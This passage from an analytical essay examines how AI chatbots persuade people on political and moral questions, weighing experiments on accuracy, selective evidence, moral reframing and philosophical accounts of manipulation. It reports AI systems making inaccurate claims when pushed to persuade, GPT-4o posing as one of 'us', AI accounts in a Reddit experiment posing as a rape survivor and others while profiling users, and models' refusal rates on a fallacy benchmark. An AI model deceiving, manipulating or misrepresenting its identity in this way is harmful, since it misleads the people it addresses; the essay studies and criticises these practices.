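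Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations whose settings should have been the most persuasive. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. These figures imply that people in those 500 conversations read roughly seven times as many inaccurate claims (about 6.6 per conversation compared with 0.9) and three times as many accurate ones (about 15.5 compared with 4.7).

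The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Asking for facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models. In their first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support for a policy from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made no clear difference to the other three models. From both experiments, they conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive.

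Some later models are still unreliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues set models against expert persuaders in 2025 and 2026, some models were more accurate on average than the experts and others were far less accurate. Chatbots also often make errors when nobody has asked them to persuade. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about the US elections and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was accurate 84% of the time, while four others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, scored between 61% and 66%.

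Error rates depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer, because a model can get nearly every claim right and still make a mistake in a large share of its answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

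### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Each then had a typed conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted one candidate, chosen at random. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the model was instructed to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

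Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News gives different figures, almost 4 points towards Trump and 2.3 towards Harris, so the rough size of the effects is more reliable than the ranking of the two chatbots. Opposition voters moved much further in Canada and Poland, by about 10 points.

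The largest shift came in a test on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The test had 500 participants, according to Scientific American. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Petrova adds that the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the candidate experiments remained a month later.

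Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots promoting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though both sides' chatbots had the same instruction to stay factual. Petrova describes typical errors, such as saying a candidate had been consistent on an issue when he or she had changed position, or attributing economic figures to the wrong administration.

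Vargiu and Nai suggest that models' uneven knowledge of the two sides could explain the gap. Gordon Pennycook, who helped to lead the research, compares the gap with the repeated finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing ones. If models learn to argue for a candidate from what supporters write online, they may also learn the supporters' errors. The automatic fact-checker could be biased, although politically balanced groups of ordinary people also found the gap. The research covers only three pairs of candidates, so it can't separate the effect of arguing for the right from the effect of arguing for these particular politicians. Rand told Scientific American that the problem was worst for the pro-Trump chatbot.

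A model may also argue better for positions it already favours. In the spoken conversations about feminism in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), models moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when they were not instructed to persuade. When they were assigned a side, their success and rhetorical techniques varied depending on which side it was. The paper proposes that a model's argument becomes less coherent when the assigned position conflicts with its own leaning. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, opposing campaigns using the same model might not get equally good arguments.

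### What a fact-checker misses

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the checkable claims from each message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100 and gave a short reason with links. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, so a claim that scored 51 counted the same as one that scored 100.

Two professional fact-checkers tested the method by rating the accuracy of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated strongly with the software's (0.84). All the messages came from the older version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show whether the software works equally well on the models that made the most errors. The researchers also chose messages that covered the whole range from accurate to inaccurate, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in ordinary conversations, where most claims are accurate. The software could also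 be consistently too strict or too lenient and still correlate strongly with the fact-checkers.

A checker also needs the right evidence. In an experiment described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best-performing model's F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by professional fact-checkers. Web search may supply good evidence on a famous statistic but very little on a local council's budget.

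Even a perfect checker of single claims would miss many of the flaws an argument can have. It would not detect that a true statistic is irrelevant, that two true statements together suggest something false, or that the text never mentions the cost of the policy. It would also give no score to a moral premise such as "this town looks after its own", because that is not a factual claim.

### True but selective evidence

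Lying means stating something one believes to be false. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense, and many of its false claims look more like errors than lies. Selective evidence is a different problem because, as Rand puts it in Waldron's account, "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

Suppose 20 towns have tried a policy, and a text describes four where it worked. If the policy worked in 16 of the 20, the chance that four towns picked at random would all be successes is 37.6%. If it worked in only eight, the chance is 1.4%. A reader who takes the four as a random sample should therefore consider this result 26 times as likely if the policy worked in 16 towns as if it worked in eight.

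But a model told to argue for the policy can find four successes in either case, so the probability of seeing them is 100% under both assumptions and the examples don't help the reader decide between them. The same four true statements can be strong evidence from an impartial source but almost worthless from an advocate. Readers can discount the examples if they know the source is an advocate and remember to take that into account.

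Omission can also be unintentional. ISD found that answers to questions in Spanish more often gave the right basic information but left out the exceptions or details a voter would need to act on it. An instruction to win the argument also favors leaving out such details.

People may judge a one-sided argument to be fair. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), agreement that an AI response "is fair" was at most 2% lower on average for balanced responses than for one-sided ones. A campaign that screened its texts with such ratings would probably approve many that are one-sided.

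### Raising objections and answering them

Leaving out the other side can make an argument less persuasive. The communication researchers Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) each combined the results of many experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention opposing arguments. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive on average than one-sided messages. Those that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them tended to be slightly less persuasive, although O'Keefe found that advertising was an exception.

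This may be because readers who already know an objection distrust a text that avoids it, and because an answer gives them something to say when they meet the objection later. An objection that the text raises but doesn't answer may just give them a reason to disagree.

This suggests that a model told to win could raise only the objections that have good answers. In the case of the lead pipes, it could admit that replacement is expensive, explain that a grant would cover most of the cost, and leave out household filters, which might protect the children sooner. The text would look more even-handed than one with no objections, but it would still omit the strongest objection.

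The evidence from conversations is less favourable to pre-empting objections. Lin's team analysed 27 rhetorical strategies, and Vargiu and Nai report that attempts to pre-empt objections were less common and less persuasive than supplying facts. The researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so the model may have tried to pre-empt objections mainly when talking to people who were hard to persuade. Unlike readers of a written message, people in a conversation can also raise the objections that matter to them, and a model that brings up others may suggest problems they had not thought of.

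An experiment could settle this by giving people the same argument with no objection, with an objection alone, or with an objection and an answer to it. The machine-written versions would need to contain the same number of facts, since answering an objection usually adds some.

### Two speeches with one skeleton

Matz and colleagues print in full ChatGPT's loyalty and fairness speeches, which show how little a moral frame can change. Each speech has five paragraphs, and they match those of the other speech one for one.

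| Paragraph | Wording in both speeches | Loyalty speech adds | Fairness speech adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do you feel a strong sense of" | Loyalty to community, country and nature | Responsibility for everyone's air and water |
| 2 | "not just an environmental issue" | A threat to people and places we love | Harm to the poor and vulnerable |
| 3 | "By taking action on climate change" | Protect those people and places | Create a fairer world |
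| 4 | "an opportunity to lead by example" | Loyalty to the natural world | Commitment to fairness and justice |
| 5 | "a future that is both" | "loyal and resilient" | "sustainable and equitable" |

The fourth paragraphs are almost identical. Of the 49 words in the fairness version, 45 appear in the same order in the loyalty version. The model filled the remaining slots with words for the requested value, and the result sometimes makes little sense. It is hard to say, for example, what a loyal future would be.

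Both speeches also have the same gap in their reasoning. The argument in the loyalty speech is that we should protect what we love, that climate change threatens it, and that we should therefore act. This conclusion follows only if the action would reduce the threat by enough to justify its cost. Neither speech contains any argument for this, and a sceptic would probably object at that point. The speeches also contain no figures, named places or opposing arguments. They include so few specific claims that a fact-checker would find little to correct.

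A better loyalty speech might describe a town that rebuilt its sea wall together, or appeal to what citizens owe the farmers who feed them.

### Moral stereotypes and borrowed prestige

Instructions that name a moral foundation can also lead a model to stereotype the reader. Crabtree and colleagues print short sample exchanges about transgender rights for all five foundations. In the purity sample, a participant says that they would not hire a transgender person. The chatbot appeals to faith traditions, the sanctity of life and later a "divine order", although the participant hasn't mentioned religion. An atheist could easily agree with one of the questionnaire's purity items, that people should avoid disgusting acts even if they harm nobody.

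Likewise, the loyalty sample moves from a participant's remark about knowing someone personally to families who stand by a relative, which follows from the remark. It then moves to military veterans, which seems to come from a stereotype of what loyal people admire. These samples illustrate the design and don't show how often such stereotypes occurred in the actual conversations, where GPT-4o argued mainly from fairness.

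In the authority sample, the participant wonders about the social implications of transgender healthcare. The chatbot answers that research from "respected institutions like Harvard and Johns Hopkins" shows that social cohesion and order improve in societies with strong protections for transgender people. The chatbot doesn't name a study, author or date, or explain how anyone measured cohesion. Thousands of researchers work at these universities, so a reader who wanted to check the claim would not know which research to look for.

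The claim also leaves out other possible causes of cohesion. Societies that protect transgender people may differ from others in wealth, education or trust in government, any of which could affect cohesion. A study would have to account for those differences to show that the protections improved cohesion. The claim mentions Harvard and Johns Hopkins but includes no explanation of how any study did this.

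The sample also conflates two kinds of authority. The moral foundation concerns respect for leaders and social order, whereas citing a university appeals to expertise, which is a reason to believe a factual claim. A person can believe strongly that children should respect their parents and still distrust Harvard professors. The chatbot's references to order and military discipline are closer to the moral foundation, but it supports them by citing unnamed "military leaders".

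An appeal to experts isn't a fallacy in itself. Earlier in the same sample, the chatbot names three medical organisations and says they have guidelines supporting transgender healthcare. A reader can check this claim, although it concerns medical treatment, whereas the participant had just spoken about equal rights.

### Different models, the same arguments

Different models also tend to make the same arguments as each other. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays from five families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, with 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 debates in *The New York Times*. They had another model extract each essay's main argument and judge which ones substantially overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments.

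The measure adjusts for the number of essays. If a group contains *n* arguments, and one of them has *d* matches among the others, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of *m* that includes it is:

*C*(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / *C*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments. In one debate, nine people wrote about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. If two of them made the same argument, the chance that either one's argument has no match in a sample of five is *C*(7, 4) / *C*(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility, so their unique rate was zero.

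The gap probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary writers. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors who want a debate tend to look for people who disagree. The researchers also used one representative argument for each model, which hides any variation between its answers. But the gap is too large for these choices to explain easily, and longer essays from *Boston Review* showed a similar gap, with unique rates of 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models.

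Asking for variety helps. When each model had to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique. A typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several people shared, but 67.8% of those that only one person made. Nobody in the debates had made many of the models' additional arguments, so the models can produce new arguments, though not necessarily good ones.

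Because a campaigner has already chosen the conclusion, the supporting reasons matter more here. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models tended to repeat general, hedged points, while people used more concrete ones. Giving a model a person's main argument, background and tone only partly closed this gap. Naming a moral foundation in the prompt may therefore change a model's vocabulary more readily than it produces a new reason.

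### Fallacies and newer models

A fallacy is reasoning that seems to support a conclusion but doesn't. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models write fallacies that deflect from a claim, such as attacking the speaker or changing the subject. Models differed greatly in how often they refused. GPT-5.5 refused on all five attempts for 48.4% of combinations of claim and prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 39.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused.

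The answers are harder to compare on fallacies, because one of the benchmark's measures counts how many of three types of fallacy appear and divides by the length of the text. Grok's answers average 65 tokens (words or parts of words), and Claude's average 493. An average-length Grok answer with one type of fallacy therefore scores 1.5 per 100 tokens, while an average-length Claude answer with all three scores only 0.6, though readers might well consider the Claude answer worse.

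*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on logical reasoning, not advocacy, and found that the share of wrong answers that matched common human errors tended to be higher in stronger models (correlation 0.36). A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more of these errors. A model with ten human-like errors among 20 wrong answers has a higher share than one with 30 among 100, but makes a third as many.

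Newer models are clearly less clumsy than the Moral Debater, which joined other people's sentences together. Some are also more accurate than human persuaders. Newer models' writing still has a sameness, which Kim and colleagues found in 2026 in models from several companies. No one has made a comparable measurement over time of stereotyped frames or vague appeals to authority. A model that can search the web should be able to name the study it relies on, but an instruction to persuade doesn't require it to.

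### Whether the faults make a text less persuasive

False claims seem to do a persuader little harm within a single conversation. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with attitude change, and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims were. This doesn't mean that falsehood persuades better than truth, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither of the large 2025 studies claims this. Outside an experiment, an opponent or a journalist may expose a false claim, which could damage the campaign behind it.

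Sameness may even help an argument. The human-preference evaluators that Kim and colleagues used favoured common arguments and machine-written essays, and Nisbett and Spaiser's respondents tended to find novel climate statements less convincing. Both results concern ratings of texts within a study, not changes in attitude. A voter who received the same speech from five campaigns might react differently.

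*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies. These experiments did not test whether naming Harvard without citing a study persuades more or less than giving a proper reference. Leaving out objections is the fault most likely to make a written message less persuasive, and a user can correct it by adding a line to the prompt.

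## When a morally framed argument is manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment instead of giving them reasons to weigh. A writer can manipulate people with claims that are all true, and can make false claims or cite vague authorities out of carelessness, without manipulating anyone. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation precisely, and they would disagree about whether moral matching counts. Someone who argues from the reader's values does offer reasons, but may not believe in them.

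### Three accounts of manipulation

The technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their 2019 definition, under which people "aren't consciously aware of" the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked as people imagine. The definition also covers a surgeon who wins a patient's agreement by quoting a 90% survival rate, knowing that a 10% death rate would have put the patient off. Nagging and guilt trips fit badly because the target can hardly fail to notice them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the pressure or the aim.

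Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Suppose a campaigner uses a purity frame to provoke more disgust at the town's lead pipes than she thinks the danger warrants. On Noggle's account she is manipulating her readers, even if every statement is true and they can see what she is doing. Noggle judges by the manipulator's own ideals, so a campaigner who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, based on whether the belief is actually false or the emotion actually excessive.

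*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account of manipulation as trickery the most influential one and credits it with avoiding counterexamples that seriously weaken its rivals. The paper still rejects the account, partly because peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick. Noggle has since extended the account to cover these cases, arguing that pressure also leads people into a mistake, because it gets them to act against their own better judgment.

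On the third account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this applies to hypnosis and brainwashing but to almost nothing in politics. If bypassing reason means any influence that isn't purely rational, far too much counts as manipulation, including graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for a job interview, and many appeals to the Golden Rule, which rely on people imagining themselves on the receiving end of an action. An argument from care about children drinking lead works in much the same way, and few people would call it manipulative for that reason alone.

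*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction for text written by machines. A model persuades rationally when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. This distinction is easier to apply than the philosophical accounts because a reviewer can look for these features in a transcript. One-sided arguments are still hard to classify, because a text can contain only relevant facts and still give a false picture, for example by describing the four towns where a policy worked and omitting the 16 where it failed.

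### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can be manipulated without anything going wrong in their minds, contrary to what two of these accounts assume. In one of his cases, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to religious voters so that they will think he is like them. The voters infer from what he says that he shares their values, which is a reason to vote for him, and his plan depends on their reasoning this way.

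A defender of Noggle can answer that these voters end up with a false belief about the candidate. Gorin therefore offers a harder case. Candidate Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She finds out which other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for her because of them do so for good reasons. He still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her arguments only for their effect and would have used bad ones if those had worked better.

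This conclusion can be disputed. Green also hides what she plans to do in office, and most of her voters oppose her environmental policies. Much of what seems wrong with her campaign may be ordinary deception about her priorities. Without that deception, she would be a politician who advocates good policies as a means to something she cares about more, which is common and not obviously manipulative.

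The case still helps us think about language models, because a model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible resembles Green. In some of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues went further and had a second model pick the reply it predicted would persuade most. The second model would pick a true and relevant reply only if it also expected that reply to persuade most.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to the objection that a program can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent, and another is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. A third is that manipulation consists in not caring whether one's influence gives people reasons, and that this lack of care can belong to whoever designed the system. On this third view, a campaign manipulates its audience if it sets a model to maximise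 attitude change and never checks how the model does so, even if nobody in the campaign meant to mislead anyone. This reply seems the most sensible for commissioned arguments, since somebody chose the conclusion and wrote the instruction.

### Arguing from values one does not hold

Moral reframing looks suspicious on several of these accounts because the writer need not hold the value they appeal to. The best defence of the practice comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "reasoning from conjecture" in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). The speaker starts from what she takes to be other people's religious or moral beliefs and tries to show that those beliefs give them reason to accept fair political principles. For example, a secular speaker might argue to a religious listener that the listener's faith supports freedom of conscience.

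Arguing from beliefs that the listener holds and the speaker doesn't can be honest, because an argument can be good even if the speaker doesn't accept its premises. If the listener's beliefs do support the conclusion, the speaker has told them something true about their own commitments, and the listener can check each step better than the speaker can. The practice also lets people with very different values reason together. If everyone had to argue only from premises they held themselves, a secular and a religious citizen might have little to say to each other on some questions.

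Rawls insisted that a speaker who argues from her listener's premises be sincere and not manipulative. She has to explain what she is doing and say that she doesn't assert the premises herself. Micah Schwartzman defended the practice at length in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), on similar conditions. The speaker should disclose that the premises are the listener's and should believe that they support the conclusion.

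For the lead pipes, an honest conjecture might read: "I would replace these pipes wherever they were, because lead harms children. But you have said that this town should look after its own, and the families in the older streets belong to it." A model can write this as easily as an argument from loyalty alone. None of the experiments on moral reframing described above tested whether disclosing the speaker's own reason makes the argument less persuasive.

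Someone who has a model write an argument finds it harder to honestly believe that the premises support the conclusion. A user who asks for a purity argument may not know whether the reader's religion supports the policy, and the model may be guessing too. The chatbot, for example, appealed to a "divine order" when the participant hadn't mentioned religion.

Rawls also had a narrower purpose than a campaign to win a vote about pipes. He wanted to help people with different doctrines accept shared principles of government. His defence can extend to ordinary policy because the reasoning about premises is the same, but a campaigner has a stronger motive to stretch the other side's values to fit the campaign's position.

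The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard in *Power and persuasion* (2016). He distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the parties share a reason and by what the persuader intends. His conditions exclude appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept, which seems to rule out even an openly declared conjecture. If this makes the conjecture manipulative, the standard is too strict, because the listener knows everything relevant about the speaker's position. Dowding accepts that perhaps no real discussion fully meets his conditions, and he offers them as a standard for judging how manipulative a discussion is.

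### The open advocate

People whose job is to argue one side have a different defence. A defence lawyer leaves out whatever helps the prosecution, and nobody in court takes the closing speech for a balanced summary. The prosecutor does the same from the other side, and the judge or jury hears both. A leaflet with a party's logo works similarly, because readers know what it is for and can expect a rival leaflet.

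The legal profession's rules show what this defence depends on. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court or, at trial, give a personal opinion about whether the client's cause is just. The most relevant rule is that when the other side is absent from a hearing, the lawyer must tell the judge every material fact that would help the judge decide, including facts that hurt the client.

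One-sided argument is acceptable in court largely because the other side will answer it. A person alone with a chatbot is more like a judge at a hearing where one side is absent. The person can look up the opposing case or ask for it, but nobody has the job of presenting it. A chatbot that people normally consult for information also carries no sign of partisanship, such as a party logo, so users who ask a neutral question and get an advocate's answer have no reason to discount it.

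Being open about advocacy makes it more honest, but doesn't stop it from persuading people. Participants in the experiment on the 2024 US presidential election knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and it still shifted their views. That isn't evidence of manipulation on any of the three accounts, since people who knowingly listen to an advocate may change their minds for good reasons.

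### Six cases

Suppose a reader who cares about loyalty receives a message arguing that the town should replace its lead pipes because "this town looks after its own". The table shows whether each version of this case is manipulation on each account, taking "bypassing reason" literally. The first three cases differ only in what the advocate believes and discloses. The others introduce a machine, a secret profile and false identities.

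| Case | Hidden influence | Noggle's ideals | Bypassing reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate shares the premise | No | No | No |
| She says openly that the premise is the reader's | No | Usually not | No |
| She hides that she doesn't share it | Only if the pretence helps to persuade | Yes, if she wants to seem to share it | No |
| A machine says "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness" | Only if the pretence helps to persuade | Yes, if the phrase is meant literally | No |
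| The message is built on a secret profile | Yes | Only if it exploits a weakness | No |
| AI accounts pose as people on Reddit | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column suggests that the literal version of the bypassing account is too narrow. In every case, the reader understands an argument and responds to it, so under this account neither an honest neighbour nor a machine that claims to have survived a rape is manipulating the reader.

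An advocate who shares the moral premise of her argument is openly giving a reason she accepts, but she can still manipulate people in other ways. If she knows that household filters would protect the children sooner, but omits them so that readers will think new pipes are the only remedy, she is trying to create a false belief. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation even if she is sincere about loyalty.

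If the advocate says openly that the premise is the reader's, her influence is no longer hidden. It is less clear whether she still manipulates the reader on Noggle's account, because that depends on what she thinks of the value. If she regards loyalty as a reasonable value that she happens not to emphasise, she isn't trying to make the reader fall short of any ideal. If she thinks loyalty is a prejudice with no place in decisions about water, she is encouraging the reader to give weight to something she considers irrelevant. Disclosure doesn't fully answer that objection, though it means she no longer disguises a bad reason as a good one.

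An advocate who hides that she doesn't share the premise can use the same words as in the first case. The reader still sees the whole argument, so whether this is hidden influence depends on what persuades the reader. A reader persuaded by the thought that neighbours deserve help would have been persuaded even knowing the advocate's view, but one who trusts the message because it seems to come from a like-minded person is responding to a false impression. Feinberg and Willer acknowledged that conservatives who read their purity text may have assumed a conservative had written it. On Noggle's account, the advocate manipulates the reader if she wants to create that impression, but not if she merely says nothing about her own values.

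In a conversation about transgender rights that Crabtree and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o told a participant that compassion was a virtue they held. Its wording was close to that of a questionnaire item, but it didn't mention the questionnaire. It later said that "for those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", contacting lawmakers or joining an advocacy group could make a real difference. GPT-4o had instructions to build understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories.

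Whether a language model can believe in fairness is an open question, but the word "us" also presents the model as one of a group of people who do. A participant who knows that the speaker is a chatbot may take "us" as a figure of speech, in which case it creates no false belief. If participants take it literally, it is manipulation on Noggle's account and misrepresentation under El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction. One way to judge such a phrase is to see what the argument loses without it. "If you believe in compassion and fairness" would give the participant the same reason to contact a lawmaker and would remove only the suggestion that the speaker belongs to the same group. A lawyer at trial would not be allowed to make that suggestion either.

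Accounts of manipulation differ most over the use of secret profiles. Suppose a campaign infers from someone's purchases and posts that they value loyalty, then sends them a sound argument from loyalty written by a person who believes it. The reader can't easily find out why they received this argument and their neighbour received another, so the influence is partly hidden. But they may end up with true beliefs and fitting emotions, which satisfies Noggle's ideals. The influence no longer satisfies those ideals if the campaign uses the profile to find people who are easily disgusted or frightened and then provokes more disgust or fear than the facts justify.

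The canvassers in the abortion experiment also fitted their appeals to each voter, but they learned the voter's values by asking, so the voter knew where the information came from and could correct it. This suggests that the wrong is more likely to lie in the secrecy than in the matching. The small gains from personal data suggest that a profile would often hardly help, but using one secretly would still be wrong.

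### The experiment on r/changemyview

The last case really happened, on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments. They didn't tell the forum's users, although its rules required commenters to disclose the use of AI. Some accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

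The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They later decided not to publish, and the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning.

This is hidden influence in three ways, because users didn't know that they were talking to a machine, that they were in an experiment or that a model had profiled some of them. It is also manipulation on Noggle's account and under El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction. Many people treat a survivor's account as evidence about what a policy does to survivors, so inventing a survivor gives them false evidence as well as a false name. The open advocate's defence also fails, because the forum's users had asked for one-sided replies from other people, not from a machine.

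A draft of the results circulated before the researchers withdrew it. Personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, against about 3% for ordinary users' comments. The profiling seems to have added very little. The researchers didn't compare comments with and without an invented identity, so the results can't show how much the false identities contributed. The comparison with ordinary users is also loose, since many of them put little effort into their comments.

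The researchers' defence raises the separate question of whether manipulation can be justified. Most philosophers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses don't think it is always wrong. One common view is that there is always a moral reason against manipulation, but something more important can outweigh it, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Crabtree and colleagues make a related point, citing scholars who regard persuasion for the sake of inclusion as a legitimate democratic good. A good cause may excuse a manipulative message, but it doesn't make the message rational persuasion. Campaigners on the other side of the transgender debate also think their cause is good, so they could use the same justification.

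### Whether readers weigh the reasons

All of this assumes that honest arguments work by giving people reasons to weigh. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this assumption in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In their third study, 663 people in the UK judged a small moral dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger online for $300. They then asked a chatbot for advice on other matters, after which it advised them to take the selfish option.

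The researchers randomly varied the support for that advice. Some participants read plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others read the recommendation followed only by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice as long as it seems good enough.

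The conclusion that good reasons add nothing is stronger than the evidence supports. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives this difference a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7 points, so good reasons could have added nothing or nearly doubled the bare recommendation's effect. The bare recommendation also repeated the two prices, so participants could see for themselves why $300 was better than $200.

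Policy arguments are different because few readers already know what lead does to children or what new pipes cost. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they supplied more facts, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the recommendation. But a long list of facts might persuade partly by looking impressive, which would be another form of deference.

*Justification optional* (2026), a related experiment with 1,269 participants, found that people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. This suggests that people defer to human advisers as well as to machines.

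People are also poor judges of how much advice affects them. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five. Each participant first read an answer by ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted their judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the version where saving the five means pushing a stranger off a bridge, it changed which answer the majority gave.

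Afterwards, 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Participants were randomly assigned the advice they read, so if they were right about themselves, the judgments they said they would have made without it should have been similar in both groups. Instead, those judgments differed depending on the advice. Among participants who knew that ChatGPT had written it, they differed by about as much as the actual judgments did. Participants had adopted the chatbot's position and believed they had always held it. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the result applies to people who were paying attention.

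Landes and colleagues similarly found that people who had read good reasons were more likely than people who had read none to say that the advice had made them rethink, although their answers had not moved significantly more. Asking readers whether an argument made them think is therefore a poor test of whether it manipulated them.

These results are a problem for any account that judges manipulation by what happens in the reader's mind. If people often defer, an honest neighbour who recommends new pipes may influence them in much the same way as a dishonest one, and partly without their noticing, since they underrate that influence. A definition that makes the honest neighbour a manipulator isn't much use. It is more practical to ask whether the persuader believes the reasons support the conclusion, whether she creates false impressions about herself or the facts, and whether she would drop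 a reason if she learned that it was bad.

A false "those of us" could be more serious when readers defer to the writer, because people who rely on a recommendation may care who is making it. The evidence on this is mixed. In another of Landes and colleagues' studies, participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than GPT-4o but were equally likely to follow the same advice from either. In a third, a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance as a way to manage a group project was as persuasive on the next dilemma as one that had given sensible advice. Telling readers that a machine wrote an argument, or that the writer doesn't share its premise, may make the argument honest without making readers examine it more closely.

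## What one-sided machine argument does to public deliberation

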